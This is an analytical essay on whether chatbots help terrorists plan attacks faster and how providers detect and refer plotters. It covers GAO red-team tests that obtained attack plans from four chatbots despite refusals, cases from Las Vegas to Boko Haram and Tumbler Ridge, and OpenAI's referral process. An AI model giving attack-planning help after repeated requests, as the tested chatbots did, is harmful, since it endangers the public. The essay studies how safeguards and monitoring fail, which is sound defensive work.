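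Persistence also makes an attacker easier to detect, though. About 100 of the 300 prompts were refused, all in a test of a single scenario that lasted less than 12 hours. A novelist or a worried student might set off a safeguard once or twice. A hundred refusals about the same attack are a much stronger signal than any single message, and a provider that looks at whole accounts should find them fairly easy to spot.

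It is unclear whether anyone at the companies was alerted to the conversations during the tests. One company suspended the covert account, but only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Neither GAO's summary nor the press coverage mentions any employee reading the conversations at the time, or any company making a *referral*, which is a report to the police about a user who may be planning violence. This is probably the most important gap in the published findings. The companies did not know about the tests and had every reason to treat the accounts as real, so GAO could have learned whether an employee was ever alerted.

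Brinsa points out that by the time of the suspension the plan "had already left the building". A suspension the next day is too late to keep the plan from the user, but it would still be early as a warning of the attack. In the invented plot, 30 days of practical work follow the planning, and the response takes seven days. If the company noticed the account a day late, the police would still have about three weeks to spare.

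Suspending the account is not enough to stop the attack in that time. The plotter still has the plan and may realise that somebody has noticed. Aum Shinrikyo appears to have attacked when it did because it expected a raid, so a suspension without a referral might even bring an attack forward.

The invented plot gives a rough idea of how many referrals defenders would need. Suppose that safeguards go off for every plotter who plans with a hosted model, as they did in all four tests, that nobody else sees the planning, and that the company refers a fraction *r* of these plotters to the police in time. The chance of timely detection is then

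1 − 0.9 × (1 − *r*)

where 0.9 is the chance that monitors miss the third step. With no referrals it is 10%. It returns to 27%, the figure without AI, when *r* reaches 0.19. The company would therefore have to refer about one plotter in five to make up for what friends and neighbours no longer see. That seems achievable for accounts like GAO's. The difficulty is picking them out from everyone else who sets off a safeguard, and GAO's tests give no idea how many such people there are.

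### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also said that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail.

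Layering is sensible, but it makes the missing information about staff review more important. A company that expects refusals to fail sometimes needs another layer to detect those failures and act on them. A suspension after the test is some evidence that one company has such a layer. The claim that newer models do better is also plausible, and GAO could check it by repeating the tests. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks.

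### Four runs and larger tests

GAO's testers got a viable plan in all four attempts, but four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the true rate were only 47%, they would still succeed four times in a row about one time in 20. GAO tested each platform only once, which shows that a plan was obtainable but gives almost no information about how often testers would get one. GAO paired companies with scenarios at random, so it could not pick the scenario each company would handle worst. Still, with one run each, readers can't tell whether a platform was weak or its scenario was easy.

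Two other tests were broader. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots using 18 scenarios. A July 2026 benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, covered 27 models and more than 2,300 requests. Tests of this size are better suited to comparing models or estimating how often a safeguard fails. GAO pursued one scenario per platform until it had a plan, then sent people to look at the places in it. A chatbot can refuse most requests in a broad benchmark and still produce a plan in a test like GAO's, as OpenAI's three responses out of 325 suggest. Testing more requests would not show whether chatbots make planning faster, because that requires measuring how long the same work takes without one.

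### From a tester to an attacker

Professional investigators played GAO's inexperienced personas. They could consult experts, and the test's rules had them keep trying for up to 24 working hours. A real beginner might give up after the first few refusals or accept a confident answer that was wrong. Real attackers also risk arrest when they type such questions into an account that a company can trace, whereas GAO's staff risked only losing the account.

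Other differences make the tests too reassuring. An attacker has no 24-hour limit and can move to another platform after a suspension. GAO tested only hosted models, so its results don't cover open-weight models, where there is no account to suspend and nobody to make a referral.

A plan also doesn't remove most of the practical difficulty, because the attacker still has to get the materials, build something that works and reach the target. Much of this depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Despite its resources, Aum Shinrikyo never managed a successful biological attack. Errors in the chatbots' plans also add work, because somebody has to visit the site to discover that a map is wrong, where others can see them.

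They might not notice, though, because watching a target and buying materials almost never gave the first clue in the foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied.

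## Attackers and armed groups that used chatbots

Unlike the investigators in GAO's test, some people who used chatbots meant to hurt others. Police statements, court filings and interviews with former fighters describe what these people wanted from the chatbots. This evidence covers steps that GAO's test left out, such as buying, practising and travelling to the target. But nobody collected it to measure time, so it often shows that an attacker used a chatbot without showing what difference the chatbot made.

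### Counting the plots

The most recent count is in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which Thomas Renard and two colleagues at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) published in October 2026. It focuses on operational uses of generative AI, which produces text or images on request, in Europe and North America, and less on the many sympathisers who use it only to make propaganda.

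The paper identifies "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots in the two regions since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI, but it analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped. The numbers are compatible because the first is a minimum, although the introduction does not explain the extra case.

Either number is a small share of all plots. The twelve plots span almost 22 months and two continents, while Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in ten EU countries in 2025 alone. About half of those 45 failed or were foiled, according to Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*. Twelve is probably also an undercount of chatbot use, because a case can enter such a dataset only if investigators find the chats and somebody makes them public. Sometimes investigators release very little. When Canadian police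 arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, they alleged that he had used AI in the possible planning but gave no details.

A sample of twelve is too small to show much about whether police stop a smaller share of plots that involve chatbots. If police stopped half of all plots and chatbots made no difference, the number stopped out of twelve would fall between three and nine about 96% of the time. The sample is also biased towards plots that police stopped, because after an arrest police can usually search the suspect's phone and prosecutors usually describe its contents at trial.

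*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) covers plots involving commercial AI tools. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), documented cases increased significantly during 2025, and plotters used AI to learn and plan faster, visualise scenarios and get interactive guidance. Part of the increase must come from the general spread of chatbots. If attackers use chatbots about as often as everyone else, chatbots will turn up in more and more investigations even if they help nobody. Investigators have also learned to look for chatbot use.

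Counts of "AI-enabled" attacks can include attacks that had little to do with chatbots. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) gives as one example the attack that killed 14 people in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, because the attacker used smart glasses with AI features. Broekaert and Clarke, who study how terrorists adopt technology, note that he used the glasses for reconnaissance. He could probably have done the same with an ordinary small camera.

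### Las Vegas

On the same day, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a serving US Army special forces soldier, had shot himself just before the explosion, which left seven other people with minor injuries. Las Vegas police announced a week later that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. He had asked it about explosives, ammunition and whether certain purchases were legal. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

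The visible preparation for this attack took only days. He asked the questions several days before the explosion and rented the truck four days before it. He may well have formed the intent before then, but police had no earlier step they could have used to stop him.

He used ChatGPT for research. For almost everything else, he relied on military experience, a rental app and things that an adult can legally buy. As a special forces soldier, he had little need for a chatbot to explain weapons. With a search engine, he might have needed a few more hours for the research, which would matter somewhat because his preparations lasted only days. But the record does not show that he would have acted any later.

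The rental, the purchases and the chat were still chances to intercept the attack, but none was much use. If the response took seven days, as in the invented plot, even an alarm at the first question would have come too late. The alarm would also have been weak, since plenty of law-abiding people ask what they are allowed to buy. To stop somebody like this, a company and the police would have to act on an ambiguous question and reach the person within perhaps three days.

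### Palm Springs

The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, took far longer. The explosion on 17 May 2025 killed him and injured four other people. In June, federal prosecutors charged a man from Washington State with supplying him with ingredients for explosives. According to their complaint, records from an AI chat application show that the bomber was researching explosives in late January. Prosecutors allege that the supplier arrived three days later to stay with him for about two weeks, and that the two experimented together. The alleged supplier died in custody in June, so the allegations never went to trial.

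The attack came nearly four months after the chat, and the planning may have started earlier. This bomber also used the chatbot for research, but in this case it did not replace a person. He had a partner who shared his interest, sent him parcels, visited him and worked with him. Each of these contacts gave a carrier, a neighbour or a relative a chance to notice something, and most came months before the attack.

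The chatbot may have saved the bomber a few weeks of reading. Whether this brought the attack forward depends on the *bottleneck*, the step that limits the whole chain because of the time, skill or money it requires. If he was waiting for ingredients or for an experiment to work, he would have finished at the same time without AI. If he didn't know what to try, the chatbot could have sped him up considerably. The complaint gives the date of a chat, which is not enough to show whether the attack came sooner because of AI.

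The provider had a much better chance of warning the police in time than in Las Vegas. An alarm in late January would have given them more than three months, about 15 times the hypothetical response time. Even a very slow referral would have been early enough if someone had recognised that the conversation pointed to an attack.

### Pirkkala

Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland. The German broadcaster DW reports that he had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. According to Finnish news reports, he wrote in the manifesto that he had planned the attack for about six months.

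Writing a manifesto is part of publicity, the last stage on Lowrance and Pfaff's list, and an attacker does not have to write one before using a knife. ChatGPT may have saved the boy some evenings of writing, but it is hard to see how that would have made the attack come sooner. He needed no special equipment or skill, and he knew the school as a pupil there.

Cook cites an EU document saying that the attacker allegedly shared the manifesto in WhatsApp groups, recorded the stabbing on Snapchat and asked on social media for somebody to save the video until his release. The manifesto's value as a warning depends on when his contacts received it. Such messages tend to appear close to the attack, as Silver and colleagues found with shooters, which leaves little time to respond.

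The provider could have seen the text earlier, while it was still a draft. A draft in which someone explains why he is going to attack people is also much stronger evidence than a question about ammunition. Requests for help with drafting would therefore have been the most useful to a monitor in these three cases, even though that help was probably the least useful to the attackers. False positives would remain a problem, since novelists and students also write such texts.

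The known preparation lasted days in Las Vegas, nearly four months in Palm Springs and around six months in Pirkkala. Preparation times varied about as widely before chatbots. Three cases are too few to show a trend, but none resembles the drop from days to minutes that Singapore's minister described.

AI could also have sped things up before the attack chain began. An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, includes all three attacks and argues that conversational AI can shape a user's grievances, fixations and intent even when no extremist is directing it. If so, AI could produce more attackers, or produce them sooner, without changing the time from intent to attack.

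### When a chatbot replaces an adviser

Before chatbots, some people planning attacks alone had help from "virtual planners", Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW. These were people in conflict zones who coached would-be attackers elsewhere over the internet. They could answer questions and offer encouragement, but intelligence agencies were looking for them and could find an attacker by watching a planner.

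An attacker can put the questions to a chatbot instead, without this risk. In Strom and colleagues' data on foiled plots, links to known suspects or to earlier terrorism gave the first clue in 17 of 68 cases, so losing such clues could be serious. It is less clear how many have been lost so far. DW's sources at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, have seen extremists on Telegram share prompts, plan together how to get the answers they want and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These extremists have a new reason to talk to each other, in channels that researchers can evidently read.

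*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a CSIS policy brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, cites a May 2026 Indian charge sheet about a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. The charge sheet reportedly alleges that the main accused learned about making explosive devices from both YouTube and ChatGPT. He also had links to al-Qaeda's branch in the Indian subcontinent. Without ChatGPT, he would still have had YouTube and the terrorist network, and investigators could have monitored the network.

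### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from north-eastern Nigeria. Boko Haram is a jihadist insurgency with two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State network, and JAS. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced 3.1 million.

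For a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed 27 former members of both factions in 57 face-to-face sessions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports the findings in full. Former members said that the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after operations. They asked for help identifying captured equipment, repairing weapons, improving explosive devices and planning attacks, and then for advice on what had gone wrong.

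Both factions set up special units for this work. ASIS International puts their size at five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They sent questions to a commander or the unit, whose members put them to one or more chatbots and sent back advice. The units also trained commanders and managed the accounts and paid subscriptions, with help from Islamic State contacts abroad.

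The units first learned from human trainers. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) cites a former commander who remembers dozens of members in a room with a big screen, where foreigners they called "the white guys" taught them to use chatbots on laptops prepared for the purpose. Former ISWAP members told Juelich about repeated visits between 2023 and 2025. One visit brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. JAS got its own trainers from other jihadist contacts.

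AI replaced outside specialists in particular subjects with outside trainers who taught how to ask chatbots about any subject. An armed group that wanted better bombs and better tactics might once have needed visits from both a bomb-maker and a military instructor, but after one course on chatbots it can ask a chatbot about both subjects.

The effect on detection depends on how many visits the group still needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group needs five visits from five specialists, and that intelligence services have a 10% chance of noticing each visit and so a 41% chance of noticing at least one. If a single visit from an AI trainer replaces all five, the chance falls to 10%. If the trainer has to come five times, it stays at 41%. Boko Haram seems to have been closer to the second case in the first few years, with repeated courses and follow-up help. Fewer visits are needed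 later, once the units can train their own people.

Setting up the units also gave security forces new things to watch. Foreign trainers are fairly conspicuous in rural Nigeria, payments for the subscriptions could be traced, and a meeting of 50 leaders is an unusual opportunity for an informant. A unit that handles everybody's questions must also know a lot about the faction's plans, so one defector or captured laptop from it could reveal more than a dozen ordinary fighters could.

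The chatbot companies hosted the models, so they could in principle see the conversations. But the units spread their questions over several accounts and platforms, and a company that sees one repair question and one question about tactics has little evidence of a planned attack. Sarah Adams notes that a chat may be the only place where all of an attacker's questions appear together, but this is more likely to be true of a teenager with one account than of a trained team.

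### Motorcycles and smaller units

Boko Haram had been fighting for well over a decade before it used chatbots, so the time from intent to attack is not a very useful measure here. A better measure is how quickly the group can solve a problem that is holding up its next attack. In an interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), a former fighter told Juelich why AI appealed to them: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

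The study's best-known example rather undermines this. Trenches around military bases were stopping ISWAP's attacks, so commanders used AI to work out how fighters could jump the trenches on motorcycles. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, they wanted to copy a stunt from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight managed the jump.

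The chatbot may have shortened the search for an idea to an afternoon. The group then had to turn a description into a physical skill, and lost more than two fighters for each one who succeeded. Motorcycle jumping depends almost entirely on tacit knowledge, so this is an extreme case. Still, AI did not remove any of the practice, which took time and space and must have been hard to hide from anyone nearby.

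A former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60. With AI's help, he said, it learned that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. HSToday quotes this as evidence of better-coordinated attacks, and it may be. Twenty fighters are also much easier to move unseen than 200, so the advice could make logistics and deployment, usually the most exposed stage, harder to notice without making any stage faster.

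The group may not have needed AI to learn this. Its commanders had just lost 60 of 200 men, which gave them strong reason to change tactics, and insurgents knew the value of small units long before computers existed.

### Interview dates and testimony

Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Press accounts give earlier dates, but Juelich should know best. Small Wars Journal puts most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, and France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) puts the latest in mid-2025. Some reporters may have confused the interviews with the events that the interviewees described, which happened mainly in 2024.

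The gap matters because the models change quickly. ADF Magazine, a publication on African security, says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, while Chow reports some AI use as late as mid-2025. Either way, they were describing chatbots much weaker than today's, with different safeguards. AI companies responded to the study that their safeguards had improved significantly since then, which Juelich did not test. But GAO's investigators got past the safeguards on all four platforms they tried in spring 2026, so the former members' experience is not obviously out of date.

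Former members of an armed group may exaggerate to seem important, play down their own part, or repeat what others told them. The 57 interviews also come from only 27 people. Repeat interviews help check whether a person's story stays the same, but they don't increase the number of witnesses. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who were in the best position to see AI in use but could easily overestimate how much it mattered to everyone else.

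It would still be surprising if the units, the laptops and the foreign trainers were all invented. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, which helped get people to talk. Members of two opposing factions described similar units and training. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own work.

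The reported results are harder to accept at face value. Former members said that their explosives became more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. In the same years, Islamic State was giving ISWAP equipment, money for subscriptions and personal instruction, any of which could have helped. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. To separate the effects, a researcher would need something like the dates of the chats and of the attacks that followed, or a comparable group that had the trainers but no AI.

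### The case for a modest effect

Many terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change much. In the CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and no large increase in sophisticated attacks.

They argue that terrorist groups prefer methods that already work, because a failed experiment can expose a network or waste scarce money. Guns and several types of bomb account for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Much of the information that a chatbot provides was also already online, though AI organises it, fits it to the user's situation and suggests a next step when something goes wrong. Finally, many attacks fail because of nerves, inexperience or bad logistics, which a chatbot does not fix. Larger operations also need money and people who trust each other, which a chatbot does not provide.

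This view has some historical support. In the 2000s, governments worried about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and later about terrorist cyberattacks that would cripple a country. Attackers in the following years mostly used knives, vehicles, guns and homemade bombs. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical and biological weapons but never showed a serious ability to use them. Experts who warn about AI may likewise be paying more attention to new threats than to common ones.

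The Cambridge study found that Boko Haram was training commanders to use AI in 2023, within a year or so of ChatGPT's release, and then gave the work to permanent units. This contradicts the part of the sceptical picture that suggests a cautious organisation would adopt AI slowly and mostly for propaganda. In hindsight, though, it fits the sceptics' own theory. Broekaert and Clarke describe research by Audrey Kurth Cronin which finds that violent extremists tend to adopt technology that is cheap, simple, easy to hide and sold off the shelf, and a chatbot is all of these. Trying out a chatbot is also much less risky than trying out a new type of bomb, since a bad answer does no harm until somebody acts on it.

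The results so far fit the sceptics' view better. Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties. The attackers in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala used vehicles, explosives and a knife. A determined person could have done everything in these cases in 2015. The twelve plots that ICCT lists make it hard to keep calling the operational use of chatbots hypothetical, but counting users does not measure how much the chatbots helped them.

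Byman and Subrahmanian also note in the brief that small improvements matter where lone attackers are already a serious risk, or where a capable group is already carrying out many attacks. Boko Haram is such a group. If each of several hundred attacks becomes slightly more effective, many more people may die even though no single attack looks new.

The brief's prediction could be checked for lone attackers. Europol's figures for 2025 suggest that about half of the attacks in the EU failed or were foiled, and most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small groups. If chatbots are making beginners more competent, plotters' own mistakes should ruin fewer plots. Statistics that counted these failures separately from police interceptions would show whether this is happening, whereas a combined total could hide a fall in one behind a rise in the other.

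More importantly, a chatbot can make an attack harder to stop even if it adds no skill and saves no time, because it can replace an adviser whom the police could have watched. Sceptics who say that chatbots add no new capability may therefore be right that attacks will look much the same, but still overestimate how many the police will detect in advance.

AI assistance can also lengthen the time in which an attack can be stopped, as long as attackers keep using hosted models, because the provider may notice something. All the chatbots that Juelich's interviewees named have providers who could have done so, and as far as the public record shows, the same is true of ChatGPT in Las Vegas and Pirkkala. But attackers may switch to models they can download and run themselves. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 downloadable text-generating models on Hugging Face in May 2026. An attacker needs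 only one good model, although most of these are variants of one another or too weak to be much help.

The companies have records that could settle several of these arguments, such as when an attacker first asked about violence and what he did with the answers. Police and intelligence agencies have other information. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, told the Washington Examiner that nobody has a safe way to combine the two, and has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share what they have. Such a centre might have helped with Boko Haram, whose units worked for years. In Las Vegas there were only a few days, and someone at the company would have had to decide to call the police. Such decisions came under scrutiny after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

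## Tumbler Ridge and the reporting of chats to police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and 11-year-old brother, at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). The shooter then died by suicide. CP24 (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account more than seven months before the shooting, after considering and rejecting a referral to the police.

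In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees saw the conversations and some wanted to call the police, whereas in the GAO tests it was unclear whether any employee saw the conversations in time.

### From the ban to the attack

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had detected the shooter's account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that the system flagged the conversations several times that month.

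About a dozen OpenAI employees read the chats, which described scenarios involving gun violence. The Next Web (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some of them saw signs of an imminent risk to others and recommended contacting Canadian police. The company's leadership decided against it. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

The shooter then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company found this account only after police had published the shooter's name. Vennavally-Rao reports that the shooter was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack, and that OpenAI has not said whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did flag it, somebody may have made the same decision twice. If they didn't, the second failure was in detection and needs a different remedy.

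OpenAI has not published the exact date of the ban, but even a ban on 30 June would have come 225 days before the shooting, about 32 times the seven-day response time in the invented plot. The interception window may have been shorter, because nobody knows when the shooter decided to attack, and the June chats may have been fantasies that came before any plan. Still, police would have had months to visit the home, talk to the family and the school, and check for guns.

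It is harder to say whether police would have acted on a report. Before the Columbine shooting, police had a complaint about one of the gunmen but never carried out the search they had planned. A report that a teenager had described shootings to a chatbot, without naming a target or a date, could have ended the same way.

### What "imminent" rules out

O'Leary writes that in June 2025 OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. This threshold considers both whether the person means to act and how soon they might do so. Requiring imminence is awkward for anyone trying to stop an attack.

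In the invented plot, the company sees the planning 60 and 30 days before the planned attack. If it referred only people it believed to be less than seven days from attacking, and the response took seven days, every referral would come too late. Reviewers surely don't apply the word "imminent" so literally, and police can move much faster when they take a threat seriously. But a company that waits for an attack to look imminent loses some of the time it gained by noticing early.

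A decent argument for waiting is that, months before an attack, a future attacker and someone who only fantasises about violence may write much the same things. A person with a date and a target is usually further along in planning. A company that drops the requirement will report more people who would never have hurt anyone.

OpenAI has loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the June account if it found it today. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published in April, still sets the threshold at an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", though reviewers may now read "imminent" more broadly. The danger in a chat is also much easier to recognise after its writer has killed eight people, so outsiders should be a little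 careful with the company's claim until they can see how it handles accounts whose outcome nobody knows yet.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, says in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that every AI company sets its own policy on telling the police. One provider could therefore report a conversation to the police while another only bans the user for it.

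### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April, The Next Web reported. The company had already promised Canada a direct contact for the police and better detection of banned users who return.

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California, where it is based. In September the company asked the court to dismiss dozens of their claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. British Columbia then sued in California too, on 21 September. Its central allegation, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, is that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral and its leadership refused. According to the filing, one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI responded with condolences and a promise to keep working with governments and police. No court has tested the allegations.

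In its argument about where to hold the trial, OpenAI says the shooting involves the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that many of the witnesses and records are there. Each of these institutions might have been able to stop the attack. A trial that examined what they knew could produce the first real evidence on whether a referral to police in June 2025 would have helped prevent it.

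Outsiders have had trouble getting that evidence so far. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to hand over the chats. In October the company went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The first public description of the chats came from a journalist at Mother Jones magazine, who had read large parts of them.

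The federal government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, on 10 June. The bill is best known for its plan to keep children under 16 off social media. It would also give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" and require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a parliamentary committee in late November or early December, according to howardalaw's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill is not yet law, and the changes made so far are OpenAI's own, which the company could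 reverse.

### From an automated flag to a police visit

OpenAI's April post describes the company's part in a referral to police, and press reports of two arrests show what can happen afterwards. Together, these sources describe five steps.

1. Software scans conversations and user behaviour for signs of trouble. It includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and lists of blocked material.
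2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged chat along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's past behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. For a small share of cases, the company investigates further and rates the risk against set criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If the company sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.
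5. The agency that receives the report finds the right local force, which decides whether to visit, search or arrest the person.

Each step takes time and can fail. If each of the five worked nine times out of ten, police would reach only 59% of the people planning an attack. In Tumbler Ridge the first two steps worked, at least for the first account, and the process stopped when the company decided how serious the risk was.

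### Two arrests after referrals

*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a report for a Korean news site, describes a 25-year-old investment bank financial analyst living in Florida. In March 2026 he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had recorded her hobbies and the places she often went, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reviewed the chats and reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with an electronic monitor for two of them.

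He had a victim, a place and a deadline, which gave police at most a month. He also told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. If that is true, he still had to get a weapon, and nobody can say whether he would have tried.

In the second case, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil told ChatGPT over about two months of plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack public places and take his own life, according to *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi* (Uçar, 2026), a Turkish report that draws on the BBC. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and the justice ministry's cybercrime unit directed the local police to him. The police detained him on 19 June and found bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope in his home.

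Those items could be preparations for a murder or things a farmer has lying around. The man denies the charges, and the investigation continues. He spent about 54 days in jail before a court released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son and the boy's mother.

The public record doesn't show that ChatGPT taught the man much or saved him time in either case. Both cases seem closer to leakage, with the user telling a chatbot rather than a person. The company that runs the chatbot can report things that the user has told nobody else.

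The farmer wrote for two months, and his case passed through OpenAI, the FBI, a ministry and a local force, but the dates of the first flag and the referral are not public. OpenAI may have waited seven weeks and the police three days, or the reverse. Researchers could replace the invented seven days with a real response time if they had the dates of the flag, the referral, its arrival at the local force and the arrest.

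### More than 200 referrals in a quarter

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to an arrest, how the total compared with earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations it had drawn the cases from.

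OpenAI also said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. As evidence, it linked to two news reports, one about the farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two arrests could come from a very useful system or from one that mostly sends police to people who were never going to act. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what police found in a random sample of the 200.

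OpenAI gives a more precise figure for its reports of child exploitation. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, it sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house between January and June 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as its referrals for violence. The gap is probably due partly to the difficulty of judging whether someone intends to kill, since software can't check for that by matching a known file, as it can with an abusive image.

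OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to any particular figures. The number of referrals that police judged baseless and the time each stage took would be especially useful.

The same post announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when the conversation shows signs that a user is fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). This limits the help a plotter gets, but it could also reduce what OpenAI learns, since a user who cannot continue may move to another service or an open-weight model. OpenAI would avoid some of that loss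 if it also reviewed the ended chats for possible referral to police, and the endings could help reviewers decide which accounts to read first.

### A false-positive example

OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use its products each week. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 120 of those people are planning violence, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It would catch 108 people who are planning violence and wrongly flag about 120,000 others, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

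Human reviewers then have to find the 108. Suppose each reviewer judges 95% of cases correctly, whether or not the person is dangerous, and a second reviewer independently checks everyone the first one flags.

| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 120 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by the detector | 108 | About 120,000 |
| Kept after one review | 103 | About 6,000 |
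| Kept after two reviews | 97 | About 300 |

After one careful review, 58 innocent people remain for every plotter. After a second, about three remain, and the company has nearly 400 people to refer, almost twice OpenAI's total for the third quarter. The real result would probably be worse, because reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If one reviewer mistakes a first-person thriller for a real plan, the next may well do the same.

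Reviewing the alarms also takes time. At ten minutes per alarm, the first review would take about 20,000 hours, a week's work for 500 people. With 100 reviewers, the last alarm would wait five weeks. The attacker in the invented plot has 30 days left when the planning ends, so a company with too few reviewers could act too late even if its detector responded instantly.

The company could make the detector less sensitive. Suppose it caught 60% of plotters and wrongly flagged 0.001% of everyone else. Reviewers would get 72 genuine alarms and about 12,000 false ones, and 50 people could read them all in a week. The company would miss 36 plotters whom the first version caught, but with a small staff it might reach more of the remaining 72 in time.

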